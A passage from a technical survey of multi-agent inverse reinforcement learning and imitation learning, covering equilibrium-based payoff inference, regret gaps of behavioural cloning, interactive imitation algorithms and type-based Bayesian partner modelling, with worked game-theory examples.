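Later work has looked for objectives that are easier to optimise. Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, turn the definition of Nash equilibrium into a contest. If x† is the observed strategy profile and θ is the vector of unknown payoff parameters, they solve

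min over θ of max over y of Σ_i [u_i(y_i, x†_others; θ) − u_i(x†; θ)].

The sum is the total that the players could gain if each of them deviated alone, from x†_i to y_i. At the start, the algorithm makes a guess at the payoffs and at each player's deviation. It then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate how much each player would gain from its current deviation, under the current payoffs.
2. Adjust the payoffs slightly to reduce the total gain.
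3. Adjust the deviations slightly to increase it.

The estimate is the average of the payoffs over all the rounds. If x† is an exact equilibrium for some θ, the minimum is zero, and every θ that achieves that minimum explains the play.

In the game with the unknown x, the row player's term is 0.1(x − 3) when x is above 3 and 0.15(3 − x) when x is below 3. The learner therefore chooses x = 3, even if the row player follows quantal response and the true value is 4.62. The "max" in this objective is taken over the players' possible deviations and does not protect the learner against a wrong solution concept.

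When each player's gain from deviating is convex in θ and the game meets some standard conditions, the payoffs that explain the play form a convex set, even if the game's equilibria do not. Finding payoffs for a known equilibrium can therefore take much less computation than finding an equilibrium for known payoffs. Goktas and colleagues prove that the number of steps grows like 1/ε² for an error of ε. For Markov games they also give a polynomial bound, but it grows like 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about a thousand.

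Their experiments show that a learner can explain play without finding the true payoffs. In simulated markets where buyers had linear utilities, the algorithm recovered the buyers' budgets in all 500 cases when those were the only unknowns. When it also had to infer how much the buyers valued each good, it recovered the true parameters in only 12 per cent of cases, although the average gain from deviating was just 0.012.

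Goktas and colleagues extend the method to cases where the learner sees only samples of play, or summaries such as market prices. The learner has to find payoffs and an equilibrium together, so they add a penalty for failing to reproduce the data. They applied this to hourly electricity prices in Spain and report half the mean squared error of ARIMA, a standard forecasting method. This result is less convincing because the stated test period, 2018 to 2020, overlaps with the final training data, which include 2018.

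### Observations that contradict one another

Observed behaviour may not be an equilibrium for any payoffs in the model. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) use a loss that averages the players' total gain from deviating across many observations, each with its own circumstances, such as that day's level of demand. For a single observation, this loss is the same function that Goktas and colleagues minimise. Feik and colleagues show how the loss relates to prediction error and compare it with an older method based on inverse variational inequalities.

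The older method uses only the slope of each player's payoff at the observed action. Take the two firms from the earlier example, where price exceeds unit cost by 12 minus total output and each firm produces 4 in equilibrium. Suppose a noisy record shows outputs of 5 and 4. By deviating alone, the first firm could raise its profit from 15 to 16 and the second from 12 to 12.25, so the suboptimality loss is 1.25. The older method extends each slope in a straight line across all possible outputs, so if these range from 0 to 10, its loss is 14. Since the payoffs here are the true ones, all of this loss comes from noise, and a learner can reduce it by choosing false payoffs with flatter slopes.

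Under suitable conditions on the game, Feik and colleagues prove that

(μ − L/2) × (squared prediction error) ≤ suboptimality loss ≤ loss of the older method.

The prediction error is the distance from the observed actions to the nearest equilibrium of the fitted game. L limits how sharply a player's payoff curves in its own action, and μ measures how strongly the game as a whole pulls the players towards a single equilibrium. If μ is greater than L/2, a small loss guarantees a small prediction error. For the two firms, however, μ = 1 and L = 2, so μ − L/2 is zero and there is no such guarantee. If each firm also has a cost of γ/2 times its output squared, a sharper version of the bound for quadratic games replaces μ − L/2 with γ/2, and a small loss again guarantees a small prediction error.

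The researchers tested the new method on simulated Cournot competition, in which firms compete by choosing quantities. They randomly generated 50 games, each with 20 firms that had rising costs and competed in seven markets. The learner saw 20 noisy equilibria from each game and had to predict equilibria under new demand conditions. With almost no noise, both the new method and the older one predicted nearly perfectly. Once the noise reached about 5 per cent of the equilibrium outputs, the older method's error rose sharply, while the new method's error grew slowly. At high noise, more data made the older method worse and the new one better.

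The advantage requires each player's payoff to be nonlinear in its own action, because the two losses are identical when it is linear. The test also only covers noise around true equilibria of the assumed kind of game, so it doesn't show what would happen if the firms were colluding.

### Players who may be coordinating

Colluding firms would mislead any of these methods. If the two firms each produce 3 instead of 4, they maximise their joint profit and earn 18 each. A learner that sees only the quantities and assumes Nash equilibrium will infer weaker demand, with an intercept of 9 instead of 12, and estimate each firm's profit at 9.

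An outcome is Pareto-efficient if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (Snow and Krishnamurthy, 2025) tests whether a group's behaviour is consistent with coordinating on such outcomes. Its main example is a group of drones that a radar is tracking. In each round t, the circumstances set a cost α_t for each type of activity, the group's total cost is limited, and agent i chooses a bundle of activities β_t^i. The group coordinates if it maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

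The test looks for positive numbers u and λ such that, for every agent i and every pair of rounds s and t,

u_s^i − u_t^i ≤ λ_t^i α_t·(β_s^i − β_t^i).

The u's are the utilities of the choices, and the right-hand side measures how much more the choice from round s would have cost in round t. Suppose two activities cost 2 and 1 per unit in the first round, and a drone uses two units of the first activity. In the second round the costs are reversed, and it uses two units of the second. It spends 4 in each round, although its choice from the other round would have cost only 2. Each choice therefore looks strictly better than the other, so no suitable numbers exist.

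These conditions apply to each agent separately, so a group whose members each maximise their own utility within their own budget will pass whether or not they coordinate. Passing shows only that the behaviour is consistent with coordination, while failing rules coordination out. The test also assumes that each agent's utility depends only on its own choice. It therefore doesn't apply to the two firms, since each one's output affects the other's profit.

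Measurement noise could make a coordinating group violate the inequalities. Snow and Krishnamurthy therefore calculate the smallest allowance that would make all the inequalities hold, which is 2 for the drone in the example, and compare it with the allowances that noise alone could require. If the analyst knows how the noise is distributed, this test limits the probability of a false alarm to a chosen level, but it doesn't limit the probability of missing a group that fails to coordinate.

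They estimate the utilities with a minimax objective. The learner chooses the u's and λ's that minimise the expected allowance under the worst distribution in an uncertainty set, which contains the data distributions within a fixed distance of the observed one. The distance between two distributions is how far, on average, the observations would have to move to turn one into the other. The estimate is therefore robust to measurement errors, but it still relies on the assumption that the group coordinates.

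### Altruism or self-interest

Two firms producing 3 each might not have made an agreement. If each cares about the other's profit as much as its own, producing 3 is also an equilibrium when demand is 12. More generally, let λ be the weight each firm puts on the other's profit. Every combination of λ and demand in which demand equals 9 + 3λ explains the same outputs. A learner that sees only these outputs can't tell selfish firms in a small market from altruistic firms in a larger one.

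Pairing one of the firms with a new, selfish partner can distinguish these explanations. If demand is 12 and the original firm is altruistic, it produces nothing and its partner produces 6. If demand is 9 and the original firm is selfish, each produces 3.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use changes of partner in a similar way in Markov games. In a group of n agents, agent i has the reward

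R_i = r_i(s, a_i) + λ_i/(n − 1) × Σ_k≠i r_k(s, a_k),

where r_i is what the agent wants for itself and λ_i is its altruism. A selfish agent has λ_i = 0, and an agent with λ_i = −1 values harm to others as much as its own gain.

They prove that observing a single group leaves each r_i ambiguous even if the learner knows every λ_i, because potential shaping still leaves behaviour unchanged. If the learner sees each agent in two groups, and the agents behave differently enough in them, it can recover every r_i up to a constant. Unknown altruism adds no further ambiguity under the same conditions. Adding one agent is enough to form three groups in which every agent appears at least twice.

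The proofs assume quantal response equilibrium with a known β. They also assume that the agents know one another's rewards and are equally altruistic towards everybody. A person who helps friends and obstructs rivals would violate the last assumption, and changing partners would then change the quantity the learner is trying to measure.

Villin and Dimitrakakis offer two Bayesian methods for estimating rewards. One assumes Boltzmann rationality. The other first infers the agents' policies, then considers rewards under which those policies are close to optimal, without assuming a particular rule for mistakes. They compared the methods with MA-AIRL and the more recent MAMQL in random games and in a cooking game with antisocial chefs. They report that their approach accurately separated altruism from the agents' own goals. Without this separation, training an agent to cooperate could plausibly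 make it adversarial, because the reward inferred from an antisocial chef would include its wish to see the other chef fail.

### Planning from different wrong games

When several players infer payoffs and act on them, each may plan from a different wrong game. *Game-to-Real Gap* (2026) studies how this affects their payoffs. Suppose true demand for the two firms is 12, but one firm has inferred 9 and the other 15. Each computes the equilibrium of its own game, so the pessimistic firm produces 3 and expects to earn 9, while the optimistic firm produces 5 and expects to earn 25. They actually earn 12 and 20.

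Neither firm could gain more than 0.25 by changing its output alone, so the outcome is close to a Nash equilibrium even though the optimistic firm earns a fifth less than it expected. The effect of an error on a firm's profit also depends on the other firm's error. If both firms know the truth, they earn 16 each. They earn only 10 each if both infer 15, but 18 each if both infer 9, because that shared mistake has the same effect as collusion.

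Differing errors can be more harmful when the players need to coordinate. Suppose one hunter has only watched pairs who hunted stag and has inferred that stag is always best, while another has only watched pairs who hunted hare and has inferred that hare is always best. Each hunter's inferred game fits everything that hunter has seen. When the two are paired, the stag hunter catches nothing and the hare hunter gets 3, although they could have had 4 each by hunting stag together.

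## Why imitating observed play can fail once others react

A learner that only copies observed behaviour can ignore payoffs and solution concepts. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, counts how often each agent took each action in each state and reproduces those frequencies. A close enough copy of a single demonstrator in a fixed environment performs about as well as the original, but with several agents we must also assume that the others will keep behaving as they did in the data.

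Suppose two petrol stations each set a high or a low price every day. If both choose the high price, each earns 10. If both choose the low price, each earns 5. A station that undercuts its rival earns 15 and leaves the rival with 2. Each station charges the high price until one undercuts the other, and then the low price for ever. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying at the high price is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Undercutting is worth 15 on the first day plus a discounted total of 45 for all later days, or 60 overall, so neither station does it.

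A learner that watches the stations sees only high prices. If it concludes that both stations always charge the high price, its copy matches the data perfectly. But a rival that undercuts the copy every day earns 150, because the copy never retaliates. That is 50 more than the rival would earn by keeping its own price high. The gain equals 5/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99 it would be 500. The threat of retaliation kept prices high, but the data contain no retaliation because neither station ever had to carry out the threat.

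### The value gap and the regret gap

*Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for a mediator that recommends actions to a group, such as an app that suggests routes to drivers. The learner is a new version of the app, and the demonstrator is an old one. Each driver sees only their own recommendation and can ignore it.

Let σ be the learner's rule for making recommendations and σ_E the demonstrator's, and let J_i(σ) be agent i's value when everybody obeys σ. The value gap is the most that any agent loses from the change of app:

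max over i of [J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ)].

Now suppose that agent i alone departs from its recommendations according to some rule φ, which gives it the value J_i(σ, φ). The regret of σ is the most that any agent could gain in this way:

R(σ) = max over i and φ of [J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ)].

The regret gap is R(σ) − R(σ_E). If the agents choose their actions independently and can deviate in any way they like, R(σ) is the Nash gap. If the demonstrators are also in a Nash equilibrium, they have no regret, so the regret gap equals the Nash gap of the copy. For the petrol stations, the value gap is 0 and the regret gap is 50.

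With only one agent, the two gaps are always equal, because both policies fall short of the same optimum. To show what changes in a game, Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation into three parts:

J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ) = [J_i(σ, φ) − J_i(σ_E, φ)] + [J_i(σ_E, φ) − J_i(σ_E)] + [J_i(σ_E) − J_i(σ)].

For the station that undercuts every day, the three parts are 90, −40 and 0. The first part compares how the copy and the demonstrators react to the same deviation, possibly in states that the data do not contain. The second depends only on the demonstrators, and the third is the loss that ordinary imitation reduces.

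A regret gap of zero doesn't guarantee a small value gap either. In the stag hunt, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. A learner that watched both hunt stag but recommended that both hunt hare would have a regret gap of zero, yet each hunter's payoff would fall by 1. Tang and colleagues prove that if the regret gap is zero for every possible reward function, with all deviations allowed, the value gap must also be zero.

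### A perfect copy with a large regret gap

Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the learner copies everything the demonstrators did, but its regret gap still grows with the length of the game. Two agents with three actions each play for H rounds and receive the same rewards.

1. In the first state, both demonstrators choose action 1. The game then follows a path on which nobody earns anything.
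2. If agent 1 switches to action 2 in the first state, the game moves to a side state, which never appears in the demonstrations.
3. If agent 1 then chooses action 2 and agent 2 chooses action 1, the game moves to a path that pays 1 per round.
4. The demonstrators would both choose action 3 in the side state. Agent 1 cannot reach the paying path alone, so neither demonstrator can gain by deviating.
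5. The learner chooses action 1 for both agents in the side state and copies the demonstrators everywhere else. Agent 1 can now choose action 2 twice in a row and earn H − 2.

The copy and the demonstrators have identical occupancy measures, so the value gap is zero for any reward function. Yet in a game of 100 rounds, the regret gap is 98. More demonstrations would not help, because none of them would include the side state. In a game with discounting, 1/(1 − γ) corresponds to the number of rounds. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) adapt the example in *Matching Multiple Experts* and obtain a Nash gap that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

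Because the agents share their rewards, agent 1's deviation in this example makes both better off. The regret gap therefore shows that the copied plan is unstable, but not that the deviation harms anyone. In a zero-sum game, a player who exploited the same kind of gap would harm the other, since one player's gain is the other's loss.

### Covering the missing states or asking about them

Single-agent methods work well if every agent follows the learned policy. If a cloned policy has an average error of ε in the states that the demonstrators visit, the value gap over H steps is at most of order εH². Inverse reinforcement learning, which lets the learner see where its own policy leads, reduces this bound to order εH. Tang and colleagues show that neither method limits the regret gap without further assumptions, and propose two algorithms that do, MALICE and BLADES. Their guarantees rely on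 a bound u on how much a single unusual action can change an agent's total reward if the demonstrators act from then on.

MALICE requires demonstrations that visit every state with frequency at least β. Under this assumption, even behavioural cloning has a regret gap of at most order εuH/β, but Tang and colleagues show that the gap can be that large. If ε = 0.01, u = 5, H = 100 and β = 0.001, the bound is about 5,000, which is useless because rewards between −1 and 1 cannot produce a regret above 200.

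MALICE simulates which states each possible deviation would lead to. It then gives more weight to copying errors in the states that the deviation makes more common, and trains the policy to reduce the largest weighted error. If this error is ε, the regret gap is of order εuH, or about 5 in the example. The learner will still struggle to make the weighted error small when it has few demonstrations from rare states.

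BLADES needs a demonstrator that can answer queries, but it doesn't need coverage. It simulates each deviation, queries the demonstrator for its recommendations in the resulting states, adds the answers to the data and retrains. The guarantee is again of order εuH. In the petrol example, the learner would query the demonstrator about what a station does after its rival undercuts it, and the answer would remove the regret gap.

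Both guarantees hold for any number of agents, but both algorithms loop over every deviation. With 20 states and four actions, a deviation assigns an action to each of the 80 pairs of state and recommended action, so each agent has 4⁸⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, deviations. Tang and colleagues describe the algorithms as idealised and leave practical versions to future work.

### How much data copying needs

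The analysis of MALICE and BLADES shows how copying errors affect regret, but not how many demonstrations a learner needs to make those errors small. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) answer that question for behavioural cloning in two-player zero-sum games. They also replace the requirement that the demonstrations cover every state with a weaker one, since an opponent exploiting the copy will visit only some states.

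Their concentrability coefficient, C, measures coverage. Suppose player 1 best-responds to the copy of player 2 but faces the original player 2. The ratio for each state is how often this pairing visits it divided by how often the demonstrators do. C is the largest of these ratios plus the largest ratio when the players' roles are reversed. A state that makes up 10 per cent of play after a deviation but only 1 per cent of the data has a ratio of 10. If the data never include that state, the ratio is infinite.

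With N demonstrations, the Nash gap of behavioural cloning is at most proportional to C/√N, so if C is ten times as large, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many demonstrations. The constants are so large that, with 20 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and C = 10, the bound requires about 230 billion demonstrations to guarantee a Nash gap of at most 1 with 95 per cent confidence. The bound is therefore more useful for showing how the error scales than for planning an experiment.

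Freihaut and colleagues prove that for any method that learns only from recorded play, there is a zero-sum game with an infinite coefficient in which the expected Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ), however much data the method has. This remains true even if the learner knows the transition dynamics. In Tang and colleagues' game, that knowledge would help, because the learner could choose actions in the side state that lead back to the familiar path. In the new game, every pair of actions in the unseen state leads to a different place, so the learner can't infer from the dynamics what the demonstrators would do there.

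These results left open whether copying works when best responses to the demonstrators themselves lead only to situations found in the data. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) uses a three-state game to show that copying can still fail. Player 2 chooses whether to move from the first state to the second, where nothing happens, or to the third, where the players play a version of matching pennies that favours player 1.

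Suppose that in the third state player 1 wins 3 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. By choosing heads half the time, player 1 earns 1 per round on average, so a sensible player 2 stays away and the third state never appears in the data. A copy of player 1, with no data from that state, might choose heads every time there. Player 2 can then go to the third state, choose tails and win 1 per round, although the same move would lose on average against the real player 1. A copy that tossed a coin in unfamiliar states would be safe with these payoffs, but the proof uses two slightly different versions of the game, and the learner can tell which version it is in only by watching enough play in the third state.

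The relevant measure is therefore C_max, which covers best responses to every policy the learner might produce. Freihaut and colleagues prove that any method using only recorded play needs at least on the order of C_max/ε² demonstrations to reach a Nash gap of ε. If the demonstrators visit the third state once in 1,000 games, C_max is 1,000, and a Nash gap of 0.1 requires at least on the order of 100,000 demonstrations. If they never visit it, the gap can stay at (H − 1)/60 or more however many games are recorded. Behavioural cloning needs about C_max²/ε² demonstrations. Another method using only recorded play might reduce the dependence on C_max, but it can't improve the dependence on ε.

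Both papers state their main theorems only for two-player zero-sum games, but their appendices extend the algorithms to more players and other payoffs. The impossibility results matter beyond two-player zero-sum games even without an extension, because they show that no method can work in all games.

### When a small copying error is enough

Bergerault and colleagues ask when a learner's copying error bounds its Nash gap in games with any number of players. The "multiple experts" in their title are the players in a single equilibrium. If the demonstrators visit every state and the copy matches how often they take each action in each state, the copy is the same equilibrium, so its Nash gap is zero.

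A copy that matches only how often the demonstrators visit each state can still fail. In a three-state example, the copy and the demonstrators both spend a third of their time in each state, but they use different actions. The demonstrators' average reward is 2/3 per round, while the copy's is −1. With γ = 0.9, the Nash gap is at least 16.7. In this example the value gap is just as large, so the copy fails even if nobody deviates.

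Small errors in the copied actions are harmless if every demonstrator has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. With n players and a copying error of ε_BC, the Nash gap is then at most

2n ε_BC / (1 − γ)².

For two players with γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.001, this is 0.4, while the largest possible gap is 20. A dominant strategy removes the problem because a copying error by one player doesn't change what is best for anyone else.

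For other games, Bergerault and colleagues add a term δ(ε_BC) to the numerator. This term is the most a player's best response can change when the others' policies change by ε_BC, with both changes measured on a scale from 0 to 2. In the stag hunt, suppose the demonstrators always hunt stag and a copy hunts hare with probability p, which is an error of 2p on this scale. Stag is still the best response if p is below 1/4, so δ is 0 for errors below 0.5, then jumps to 2.

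The bound is much less useful for equilibria in which players randomise. In the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt, each player hunts stag 75 per cent of the time. If the copy hunts stag 74 per cent of the time, the other player's best response is always to hunt hare, so δ is at least 1.5. With γ = 0.9, the bound is then at least 150, far above the largest possible gap. Yet the other player gains only 0.04 per round by switching from stag to hare. Bergerault and colleagues suggest that adding an entropy bonus to the game could help, because best responses would then change gradually.

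They also prove that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given copying error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even if the learner knows all the payoffs. Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding a Nash equilibrium.

### Learning interactively

If the recorded play doesn't cover enough states, the learner can ask the demonstrators what they would do in other states. BLADES does this, but its complexity is exponential because it has to consider every deviation. Freihaut and colleagues developed three interactive algorithms that avoid this.

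| Method | What the learner needs | Data needed for a Nash gap of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Recorded play with a finite C_max | C_max²/ε² |
| MAIL-BRO | Answers from the demonstrators and a way to compute best responses | 1/ε⁴ |
| MURMAIL | Answers from the demonstrators | 1/ε⁸ |
| MAIL-WARM | Answers from the demonstrators | 1/ε² |

(The last column leaves out factors that depend on the size and length of the game.)

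MAIL-BRO repeatedly finds the best response to the current copy, queries the demonstrator in the states that response leads to, and corrects the copy there. But the learner doesn't know the rewards, so it normally can't compute a best response. MURMAIL instead trains an opponent to reach the states where the copy differs most from the demonstrator. This works without the rewards, but the learner must train a new opponent in every round, and halving ε multiplies the upper bound on the number of queries by 256.

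MAIL-WARM, from Freihaut and colleagues' second paper, does its exploring in advance:

1. Let the demonstrator play as player 2. For each state and each round of the game, train player 1 to reach that state in that round.
2. Play many games in which player 1 uses one of these trained policies at random, and record what player 2 does.
3. Clone player 2 from these records.
4. Swap the roles and repeat.

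Halving ε now only quadruples the number of questions, which is provably the best rate any interactive method can achieve. But the bound on the number of questions also grows with the seventh power of the game's length and the cube of the number of states. The demonstrators must also play at length against opponents who behave strangely, and respond as they would in a real game, which seems easy for a chess program but harder for a bus driver.

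One test of the method used a game with 72 states, in which two players race to a goal on a three-by-three grid and the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. Behavioural cloning's Nash gap stopped shrinking with more data, though it was lower when the demonstrations mixed several equilibria and so covered more states. The gaps for MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM kept shrinking, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer questions than MURMAIL. In an earlier test on a game built to be difficult, behavioural cloning failed when the coefficient was infinite but could be more efficient than MURMAIL when it was finite. Recorded play can therefore be the better source if it covers the right states.

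### Generalising to unseen states

All these methods treat each state as unrelated to the others. A person who has watched many games of noughts and crosses can often guess a good move in a new position because it resembles one they have seen. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of generalisation in linear Markov games. In these games, if the other players act as the demonstrators did, each player's expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features of the state and the player's own action. The paper presents the two-player zero-sum case, but its proofs cover any number of players.

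In these games a coefficient based on features replaces C_max, and it can be much smaller. A state that never appears in the data does no harm if its features resemble those of states that do, but the features still have to describe the game correctly. If every state has the same features, the coefficient is as low as it can be, but the learner can't represent a game in which actions have different consequences.

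Viano and colleagues tried three sets of features on the same grid. Behavioural cloning fitted the training data perfectly but still had a large Nash gap when it used a separate feature for each state and action, or 80 features based on similarities between states. Its gap fell to zero when it used features from a linear neural network. Good features can therefore make copying safe, but a perfect fit to the data doesn't show that the learner has found them.

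The researchers also developed an interactive algorithm that rewards the exploring player for reaching combinations of features that the data cover poorly. The number of questions it needs depends on the number of features, not states. On the grid, it reduced the Nash gap with both feature sets on which behavioural cloning had failed, and did so faster with the smaller set.

A version of the interactive method that uses deep neural networks has no such guarantee. It learned from programs that play noughts and crosses and Connect Four perfectly. In noughts and crosses, it reduced the Nash gap, but behavioural cloning did not. Connect Four is too large to calculate the gap exactly, so the researchers measured how often the copy won when it moved first. A perfect copy would win every game, because the first player can always force a win. As the researchers added more noise to perfect opponents,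 the interactive method's win rate rose from 32 to 97 per cent, and behavioural cloning's rose from 0 to 54 per cent. Against an opponent trained to exploit the copy, the interactive method won 21 per cent of games and behavioural cloning won none.

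## Tracking a partner whose strategy is not among the hypotheses

A learner that acts alongside its partner can revise its model of the partner as they interact. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) studies a common way of doing this, the type-based method. The learner starts with a list of types. Each type is a complete strategy, a program that takes the history so far and returns a probability for each of the partner's possible actions. The learner gives every type a prior probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each action.

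The learner then chooses the action a with the highest value,

value(a) = Σ_θ Pr(θ | h) Σ_b π_θ(b | h) Q(a, b),

where h is the history, b is a possible action of the partner, and π_θ(b | h) is the probability of b under type θ. Q(a, b) is the payoff in this round plus the value of continuing to plan in the same way. Because every type is a complete strategy, the learner can plan for situations it has never seen, which a behavioural clone cannot do. The cost of exact planning grows exponentially with the number of players, actions and states.

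The types can come from experts, from a description of the task or from records of past behaviour. A language model can also judge how well a hypothesis fits. *AutoToM* (2025), for example, gives a language model a person's previous belief and latest observation, then asks whether a statement about the person's current belief is likely. Its prompts include behavioural models in plain English, one of which is that someone who wants to help is likely to say only what strictly reflects their belief. A learner that relies on this assumption could misread the goal or belief of a friend who tells a white lie.

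### When beliefs give the truth some weight

In 1993, Kalai and Lehrer proved that a Bayesian player's predictions of future play become arbitrarily accurate if its beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to the truth, meaning that the player gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in reality. A learner meets this condition if the partner has a fixed type that is on the list and every listed type has a positive prior probability. Albrecht and colleagues extend the result to games with changing states.

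The condition covers events in the infinite future as well as the next few actions. The earlier learner, which considered only cooperation rates of 0.8 and 0.3, gave positive probability to every finite sequence of actions. But it gave zero probability to a long-run cooperation rate of 0.5, which was certain to occur. The theorem therefore did not apply, and the learner reached odds of 900 to 1 for a false hypothesis.

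A learner can predict its partner accurately without identifying the partner's type. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the partner cooperates as long as the learner does, but each time the learner defects, the partner may start defecting for ever, with a chance of 10 per cent for one type and 50 per cent for the other. A learner that always cooperates predicts its partner perfectly but never finds out which type the partner is. If the learner defects once and the partner starts defecting for ever, the odds move to 5 to 1 in favour of the second type and stay there.

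Even when the right type is on the list, the prior can have lasting effects. Albrecht and colleagues tested ten ways of setting the prior in 78 simple two-player games, giving the learner ten types that always included the true one. The learner often identified its partner within three to five rounds, yet the prior affected the learner's payoffs much later, because the learner's first few actions had influenced how the partner played. A prior that favoured types against which the learner could earn a lot consistently raised its payoffs.

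### Why mutual modelling is difficult

If every player gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies and responds optimally to its beliefs, play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. Game theorists say such beliefs contain a grain of truth. Beliefs like these are hard to guarantee because the other players are also learning, so each player's hypotheses must include the strategies that result from the others' learning.

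*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each type on the list cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One type never defects first. The best response to any belief over these types is to cooperate until the other player seems too likely to defect soon, and then defect forever. That strategy is also on the list, so two such learners can model each other correctly.

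Adding Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action, breaks this property. A learner that thinks its partner might defect in round three may do best to defect in that round, then return to cooperation if the partner turns out to be playing Tit for Tat. No type on the list does this, and adding one that does would change the best responses again. A Bayesian learner usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is modelling, and two players cannot each be more powerful than the other. Albrecht and colleagues cite results by Nachbar and by Foster and Young showing that, in certain games, players cannot both predict correctly and respond optimally to their beliefs.

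Leike and colleagues avoid the problem with a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs. A program can use it to check whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle prevents paradoxes by randomising some of its answers. For example, a program could be written to look up which of two outputs it is more likely to produce and then produce the other. The oracle gives each answer with equal probability, so both outputs are equally likely. The true probability is then exactly p, which is 1/2 here, and the definition allows any answer in that case.

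Leike and colleagues use this device to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs over the class. The oracle is not computable. A program can produce approximations that converge to its answers, but nobody can tell how close the current approximation is. The result shows that a large class with a grain of truth exists, but it does not give a practical learner a list of hypotheses it can use.

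A grain of truth is also not enough if the learner doesn't know the environment. A Bayesian learner may avoid an action because it believes the action might cause permanent harm, and so never discover that the action is safe. Leike and colleagues prove that players converge to approximate Nash equilibria if they use Thompson sampling instead. In Thompson sampling, each player draws a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if that hypothesis were true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the oracles from binary symbols to larger sets of actions and observations. It also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future policy.

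### Partners who change type

Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions under each type, so one action with zero probability under a type eliminates that type permanently. Suppose one type always plays A, another always plays B, and the partner switches between them at random. Once the learner has seen both actions, both types have zero probability and the update is undefined.

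Albrecht and colleagues propose adding the probabilities instead of multiplying them. In this example, the learner's beliefs then converge to the correct 50 per cent for each type. But adding can give the wrong answer for a partner who never changes. Suppose the learner considers two types, one that always plays A and one that plays A or B with equal probability, and the partner always plays A. After t rounds the totals are t and t/2, so the learner always gives the first type a probability of two-thirds and the second one-third. Multiplying would have identified the right type. Albrecht and colleagues prove that adding works if, in the long run, the types stop choosing the same actions as one another and stop randomising.

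A learner with several partners may also need to track which types occur together. If two partners each play A half the time but never play the same action, separate beliefs about each partner give each of the four combinations of actions a probability of 25 per cent, although two of them never happen. The learner can fix this by keeping a total for every combination of types, but five partners with ten types each require 100,000 totals instead of 50.

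All these guarantees require the partner's true types to be on the list.

### Wrong types and endless loops

A learner can complete its task even when its list of types is wrong. In another example from Albrecht and colleagues, the partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the task ends when the learner chooses the same action as its partner. The learner's list contains a type that always goes right and a type that repeats the sequence left, right, right. Each type is wrong about half the time. But both correctly predict that the partner will go right in the second round, so the learner completes the task by then whatever it believes.

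Suppose that the list contains only a type that alternates between right and left, starting with right. The learner expects right in the first round and goes right, but the partner goes left. In the second round the learner goes left and the partner goes right. This continues forever, and the learner expects to succeed in every round. Albrecht and colleagues call such a list critical because it can lead the learner into a set of situations that it never leaves, where it believes its actions will complete the task but different actions are needed.

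One way to find out which lists are safe is to compare the learner with an ideal version that always knows its partner's type. If the list is not critical, and the learner only chooses actions that the ideal version might also choose, both complete the task with the same probability, assuming that neither discounts the future. They are also equally likely to finish by any given deadline under a stronger condition, which requires that the states can be grouped so that both move between groups with the same probabilities.

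Existing software can check the stronger condition, but only if the partner's true types are known, so the check is more useful to a designer testing a list against known partners than to a learner facing an unknown one. A learner can instead add a model to the list and fit it to the partner's behaviour during the interaction. If that model is guaranteed to become accurate, the list eventually stops being critical. In the example, any standard method would soon learn that the partner alternates, starting with left.

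### Testing the model against observed actions

Beliefs over a list show only which type fits better than the others. If the list has one type, its probability stays at 100 per cent however badly it predicts, provided that it never calls an observed action impossible. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, developed a test of whether a model is right, without comparing it with an alternative. They begin with an example in which a partner has three possible actions and the model's predictions change every round. One way to score each observed action is to divide its predicted probability by that of the most likely action:

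| Round | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Observed action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

All of these actions had nonzero probability under the model, but the average score is only 0.47. If the model were correct, the expected average would be 0.81, and an average of 0.47 or less would occur about 0.3 per cent of the time.

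In a long interaction there are too many possible sequences for an exact calculation, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy use simulation:

1. Draw an imaginary sequence of actions from the model's predictions, with one action for each round played.
2. Compare the observed sequence with the imaginary one, using the statistic T = (1/t) Σ_τ [z(observed) − z(imaginary)], where z is the score for the first τ actions and the sum runs from τ = 1 to t.
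3. Draw more imaginary sequences, usually 50, and calculate T for each of them in place of the observed sequence. This shows how much T varies when the model is right.
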